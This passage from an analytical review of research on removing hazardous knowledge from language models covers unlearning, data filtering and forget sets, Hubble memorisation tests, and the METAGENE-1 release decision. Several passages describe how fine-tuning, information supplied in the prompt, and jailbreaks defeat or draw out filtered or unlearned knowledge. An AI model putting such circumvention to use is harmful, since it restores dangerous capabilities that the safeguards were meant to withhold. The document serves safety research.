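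A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, and filtering and circuit breaking together resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. Adding documents full of deliberately false biology to the training data didn't help, and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps by making the models better at guessing.

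The models were also fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained only until accuracy on the public WMDP biology questions reached 50%, and a much more capable model might infer some of what the filter had removed.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot took a similar approach with a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data because it planned to publish the weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

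Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training. Leaving material out of the later training can't remove what K3 had already learned, which is one likely reason the effect was modest. Exploiting software flaws also depends heavily on general programming ability, which Moonshot was trying to improve.

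## Neiswanger's own work on unlearning and biological risk, 2025

Unlearning and data filtering both need someone to decide which texts carry hazardous knowledge. Experts made that decision for WMDP's biology forget set. In their August 2025 paper, Zhu and colleagues had a language model write the forget set instead. Neiswanger is the last author, and the paper is his work most closely connected to the WMDP study, since it uses the study's questions, its forget sets and RMU.

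Hubble, another of Neiswanger's 2025 projects, is a set of language models for studying memorisation and includes a test of RMU. METAGENE-1, also from 2025, is a model trained on genetic material from sewage. It raised the question of whether to publish a biological model that someone might misuse.

### A forget set written by a language model

Zhu and colleagues write that building a forget set by hand can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, citing the WMDP study. The cost reported in that study was for the questions, though, so the forget sets alone probably cost less. The larger difficulty is that every new subject needs new experts.

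Collecting texts with less care can badly damage a model's unrelated abilities. CTFTime, an existing cybersecurity set, consists of write-ups of hacking contests taken from a website. When Zhu and colleagues used it with RMU, Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, fell from 50.2% to 4.5%.

Their own method needs only the name of a subject, such as "biosecurity". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then writes a sort of textbook in three steps:

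1. It names ten subfields of the subject.
2. For each subfield it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences: elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD. This gives 800 bullet points.
3. It writes five chapters on each bullet point, or 4,000 in all.

The researchers split the chapters into sentences and keep the 20,000 longest.

Much of the resulting set is harmless. The published samples include a passage on tea-drinking in Asian cultures and one that compares computer logs to diaries. This makes the set safer to share than a collection of detailed papers on biological threats. But unlearning then has to generalise from broad introductory material on a subject to its dangerous parts, and may also remove a lot of ordinary knowledge.

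### How the textbooks compared with expert-made sets

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on biosecurity, cybersecurity and the Harry Potter novels, an example of copyrighted material. They used two models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, and three unlearning methods: RMU, representation rerouting and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). ELM trains a small set of added weights to make text about the subject less likely. The retain set was always Wikitext, as in the WMDP study.

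They compared the textbooks with the WMDP forget sets and with two simpler alternatives. The first was a list of 20,000 key facts about the subject, generated by GPT-4o-mini. The second was a set of existing documents filtered for "Biology" and "Computer Science" in general. This second set is a rather weak competitor because it covers a great deal that a model ought to keep.

To rank the results, Zhu and colleagues combined forgetting and damage into one number, which they call unlearning utility:

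$$\mathcal{U} = -0.5\,S_f + 0.5\,S_r$$

Here $S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on the subject the model should forget, and $S_r$ is the average percentage change on three general tests. With RMU and the expert-made biology set, for example, Mistral-7B's WMDP biology score fell 54.2%, from 67.5% to 30.9%, and its general scores fell 5.2% on average. The utility is therefore $0.5 \times 54.2 - 0.5 \times 5.2 = 24.5$.

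The table shows utility averaged over the six combinations of model and method. For Harry Potter, the "expert-made" set is excerpts from the novels. "Chapters only" is a version of the textbook without the subfields, audiences and bullet points.

| Subject | Expert-made | Textbook | Chapters only | Listed facts | Filtered documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 22.4 | 17.8 | 14.2 | 8.7 | 14.5 |
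| Cybersecurity | 15.0 | 17.3 | 16.9 | 14.1 | 7.4 |
| Harry Potter | 15.9 | 28.1 | 21.7 | – | – |

Zhu and colleagues describe the textbooks as comparable to the expert-made sets. That is fair for cybersecurity but generous for biosecurity, where the expert-made set did better in five of the six combinations. The gap was widest for RMU on Llama 3, where the expert-made set lowered the WMDP biology score from 71.0% to 27.8% and the textbook lowered it only to 49.2%. On Mistral-7B, RMU lowered the score to 30.9% with either set.

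In cybersecurity, the textbook has the higher average only because the expert-made set failed badly once, reducing Mistral-7B's mathematics score to 3.7% when used with representation rerouting. The expert-made set did better in four of the other five combinations, mostly by small margins.

The textbook did best in all six Harry Potter comparisons. When RMU used excerpts from the novels, Llama 3's mathematics score fell from 75.3% to 20.6%, but with the textbook it fell only to 73.3%. One likely reason is that the excerpts are mostly ordinary English prose, while a textbook about Harry Potter repeats the names and facts that set the novels apart. The test also consists of factual questions, which favors the textbook. It doesn't measure whether the model can still recite passages from the novels, which is the more obvious copyright problem.

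Small differences in these results deserve little weight. In two of the Harry Potter comparisons, the paper reports identical test scores for the excerpts and the textbook but different utilities, so at least some of the rows contain errors. The utility measure is also a little odd, because it rewards scores below chance. Listed facts about cybersecurity had the highest utility of any set for RMU on Mistral-7B, 22.1, partly because they pushed accuracy down to 23.0%. A model that guessed at random and had lost no other abilities would have scored only 19.9.

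### What made the textbooks work

Zhu and colleagues expected varied texts to work better, so they removed the intermediate steps one at a time. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which is higher when the texts in a set share more word sequences. For biosecurity, Self-BLEU rose from 0.758 for the full method to 0.930 for chapters only, and average utility fell from 17.8 to 14.2. The Harry Potter results followed the same pattern. In cybersecurity, repetition also increased, but utility hardly changed.

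The results for RMU differ from the averages in a way that matters for WMDP. With RMU, the chapters-only version did better than the full textbook on biosecurity for both models (26.8 against 22.4 on Mistral-7B, and 20.3 against 15.5 on Llama 3). On cybersecurity, it did better for Llama 3 and tied for Mistral-7B. The benefit of variety in biosecurity came from the other two methods, especially representation rerouting on Llama 3, where utility fell from 21.4 to 5.0 without the intermediate steps. Perhaps RMU needs less variety because it has a single target, but the paper doesn't test this.

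The researchers also asked two larger language models which of two samples was more relevant to the subject. The models usually chose the textbook, although in cybersecurity one chose both the WMDP set and the listed facts over it. This is weak evidence of quality, since a biosecurity textbook can be highly relevant to its subject and still contain little that would help an attacker.

A more useful experiment had the smaller models write the textbooks instead of GPT-4o-mini. With representation rerouting on biosecurity, Mistral-7B had a utility of 29.0 using its own textbook, compared with 21.5 using GPT-4o-mini's and 29.4 using the expert-made set. Llama 3 did worse with its own textbook, which gave it a utility of 12.7, than with GPT-4o-mini's, which gave it 21.4. For Harry Potter, it made almost no difference which model wrote the textbook.

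### What the study leaves open

Zhu and colleagues measured each model right after unlearning. They did not test whether fine-tuning could bring the knowledge back, or try to jailbreak the models, although resistance to jailbreaks is part of their case for unlearning. In tests by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning undid both RMU and representation rerouting. A better forget set might make these methods more resistant if it reached more of the hidden knowledge, but Zhu and colleagues do not show that it does.

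The textbooks don't clearly solve the problem of excessive forgetting either. Representation rerouting reduced Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU's computer security questions from 77.0% to 35.0% with the textbook and to 22.7% with the WMDP set. Both are severe losses in a subject that a general-purpose model should know.

In practice, the method also needs a test of the knowledge to be removed, despite the claim that it needs only the name of a subject. For RMU alone, the researchers tried 72 combinations of settings and random samples for each forget set, then reported the average of the three with the highest utility. Calculating utility requires such a test, and they used WMDP. A developer who wanted to remove knowledge of a new subject could generate the textbook cheaply but would still need good questions to choose the settings, and experts would probably have to write them.

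### Later work on forget sets

The textbook study appeared at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling, and other researchers have since worked on the same problem. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites the study as an example of recent work that uses language models to generate the forget sets.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, object that a textbook written by an outside model may not match the target model's knowledge. Their method, BiForget, has the target model write the texts. It first prompts the model for material on a list of concepts, then uses jailbreaks to draw out knowledge that ordinary prompts miss. It also keeps question-and-answer pairs to which the model assigns unusually high probability, a sign of memorisation. BiForget stops when new texts add little variety. For Harry Potter, Xu and colleagues report more relevant and more varied texts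 than the textbook method produced, with half as much data. They also report better forgetting and less damage across tests that include WMDP.

The objection is reasonable, but Zhu and colleagues had already tried textbooks written by the target model, and the results depended heavily on the model. The larger change in BiForget is the use of jailbreaks. For weapons knowledge, a successful jailbreak produces material that nobody wants to store or share, so a developer would have to guard such a forget set much more carefully than a textbook.

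*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) also cites the textbook study, but deals with requests to stop a model reproducing a particular song or book. The person asking may not know which documents, quotations and near-copies in the training data are responsible. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* therefore treats choosing the forget set as a separate task and provides a benchmark for it, CleanSlate.

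### Hubble: a test with a known right answer

Researchers using WMDP usually can't compare an unlearned model with one that was never trained on the hazardous texts. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, make this kind of comparison possible by planting their own texts in the training data. Neiswanger is ninth of the ten authors.

Hubble's main models come in pairs. The "standard" model trains on ordinary web text, and the "perturbed" model trains on the same text with added passages, including book extracts, biographies and test questions. The researchers randomly assign each passage to appear between zero and 256 times. They also remove web documents that match the added passages, so they know quite precisely how often the model has seen each one. The additions make up only 0.016% of the largest training set, which has 500 billion tokens. Because the standard model trains without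 the added passages, it shows roughly what perfect unlearning of them should achieve.

For the unlearning test, Wei and colleagues used the perturbed model with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training. They took two kinds of text, extracts from little-read books and invented biographies, and divided each into three groups:

- **Unlearn**: half of the passages that the model had seen 256 times. The method should remove these.
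- **Keep**: the other half of those passages. The model should remember them as well as before.
- **Unseen**: similar passages that the model had never seen.

For the book extracts, they measured the probability the model assigned to the text. For the biographies, they gave the model the earlier part of a biography and checked whether it could pick the correct next detail, such as the person's university. Ideally, the unlearned model would match the standard model on the Unlearn group and the perturbed model on the other two.

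They tried a range of settings for RMU, representation rerouting and SatImp, which trains all the weights and counts some tokens in the forget set more heavily than others. None of the three reached the ideal, though SatImp generally came closest. Each weakened the model's memory of the Unlearn group but also damaged its performance on Keep and Unseen.

The methods worsened the perturbed model's predictions on Unseen, even though it had no memory of those passages. Reading many similar biographies had taught the model how such biographies usually go, and it predicted new ones better than the standard model did. The methods removed some of this general skill along with the particular facts.

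Wei and colleagues tried to remedy this by replacing Wikitext with the Keep group as the retain set, which then specified exactly which neighbours to protect. The overall pattern stayed the same, and RMU and representation rerouting did worse. In 2024, Li and colleagues also found that RMU worked less well with harmless biology and computing texts in the retain set. These two quite different experiments suggest that RMU has difficulty separating similar texts.

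However, the test concerns copyright and privacy, and none of its texts relates to weapons. It is also stricter than WMDP in one respect, because someone removing a private biography wants every other biography left alone, while someone removing knowledge of biological weapons might accept losing some closely related virology. A passage repeated verbatim 256 times in the training data may also be stored differently from knowledge scattered over thousands of papers. Hubble is therefore good evidence that RMU is imprecise, but it doesn't measure how much hazardous knowledge RMU leaves behind. Wei and colleagues also didn't test relearning.

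Hubble's other experiments point to ways of reducing memorisation during training. Models memorised a passage less strongly when it was repeated the same number of times in a larger training set. In the smaller models, with 1 billion parameters, memorisation of passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end. A developer could therefore put sensitive texts early in training and use a larger training set. This might help with private details that appear in a few documents, but it seems less promising for hazardous biology, which a model can pick up from many sources throughout its training.

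### METAGENE-1 and the decision to publish

*METAGENE-1* (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2025) came out in January 2025, before either of the unlearning papers. It describes a 7-billion-parameter model that processes DNA and RNA instead of words. Neiswanger is the last author. The first author, Ollie Liu, also co-authored the textbook study. The team included researchers from USC, the AI company Prime Intellect and the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which monitors genetic material for signs of new pandemics.

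The Observatory and its partners collected sewage in several American cities over six months. Sewage contains traces of tens of thousands of species, including the microbes and viruses that people carry, so a new pathogen might show up there early. The model learned from more than 1.5 trillion base pairs, the letters of genetic code. It scored 93.0 on a test of distinguishing fragments of human viruses from other fragments, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best of four earlier models scored 87.9.

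A model that can recognise pathogens could in principle help someone design one. Liu and colleagues considered this risk before publishing METAGENE-1's weights and concluded that it was minimal. They argued in part that the model is no larger than the biggest open genetic models already available. Such models also accept only genetic sequences as input, so users can't give them complicated instructions as they would a chatbot. METAGENE-1 was trained mainly on fragments of 100 to 300 base pairs and can process only 512 tokens at once, which makes it better suited to recognising short fragments than to designing whole genomes. They weighed this limited risk against the value of an open tool for detecting pandemics.

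The argument is plausible, but it rests on the model's design. The paper reports many tests of how well METAGENE-1 detects and classifies sequences, but none of how much it could help with misuse. Some of the limits are also harder to overcome than others. Anyone can fine-tune the published weights on different genetic data, but extending the model to much longer sequences would take more work.

Liu and colleagues are more cautious about future models, warning that larger ones of this kind could be more dangerous. They commit to thoroughly evaluating safety and possible misuse before any open release of a more capable version. According to the release announcement, Prime Intellect's *METAGENE-1* (2025), the team was developing safety benchmarks for this purpose.

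The WMDP study instead proposed that only approved users should have the version of a language model with hazardous knowledge. The two positions are compatible, since a chatbot that can explain virology to anyone poses different risks from a model that classifies DNA fragments. Unlearning would also make little sense for METAGENE-1, because a model without knowledge of pathogens couldn't detect them.

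### Neiswanger's individual share

The commitment on safety evaluation is a joint statement by seven authors, so it can't be read as Neiswanger's personal view. Liu and Neiswanger are the corresponding authors for METAGENE-1, which suggests a leading role but doesn't show who wrote the safety section. Prime Intellect's announcement lists all seven as developers without specifying who did what.

The two papers on unlearning also contain no statement of who designed the experiments, ran them or wrote the text. Neiswanger was the last author of the textbook paper and a faculty member working with student authors, so he probably supervised at least part of that project, but his individual contribution is otherwise undocumented.

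Willie Neiswanger has no known talk or post giving his own opinion of unlearning. His homepage announces METAGENE-1 but doesn't mention unlearning in either his research description or his news. The news stops in February 2025, six months before the textbook paper, so the omission is little evidence of how important he considers the subject.
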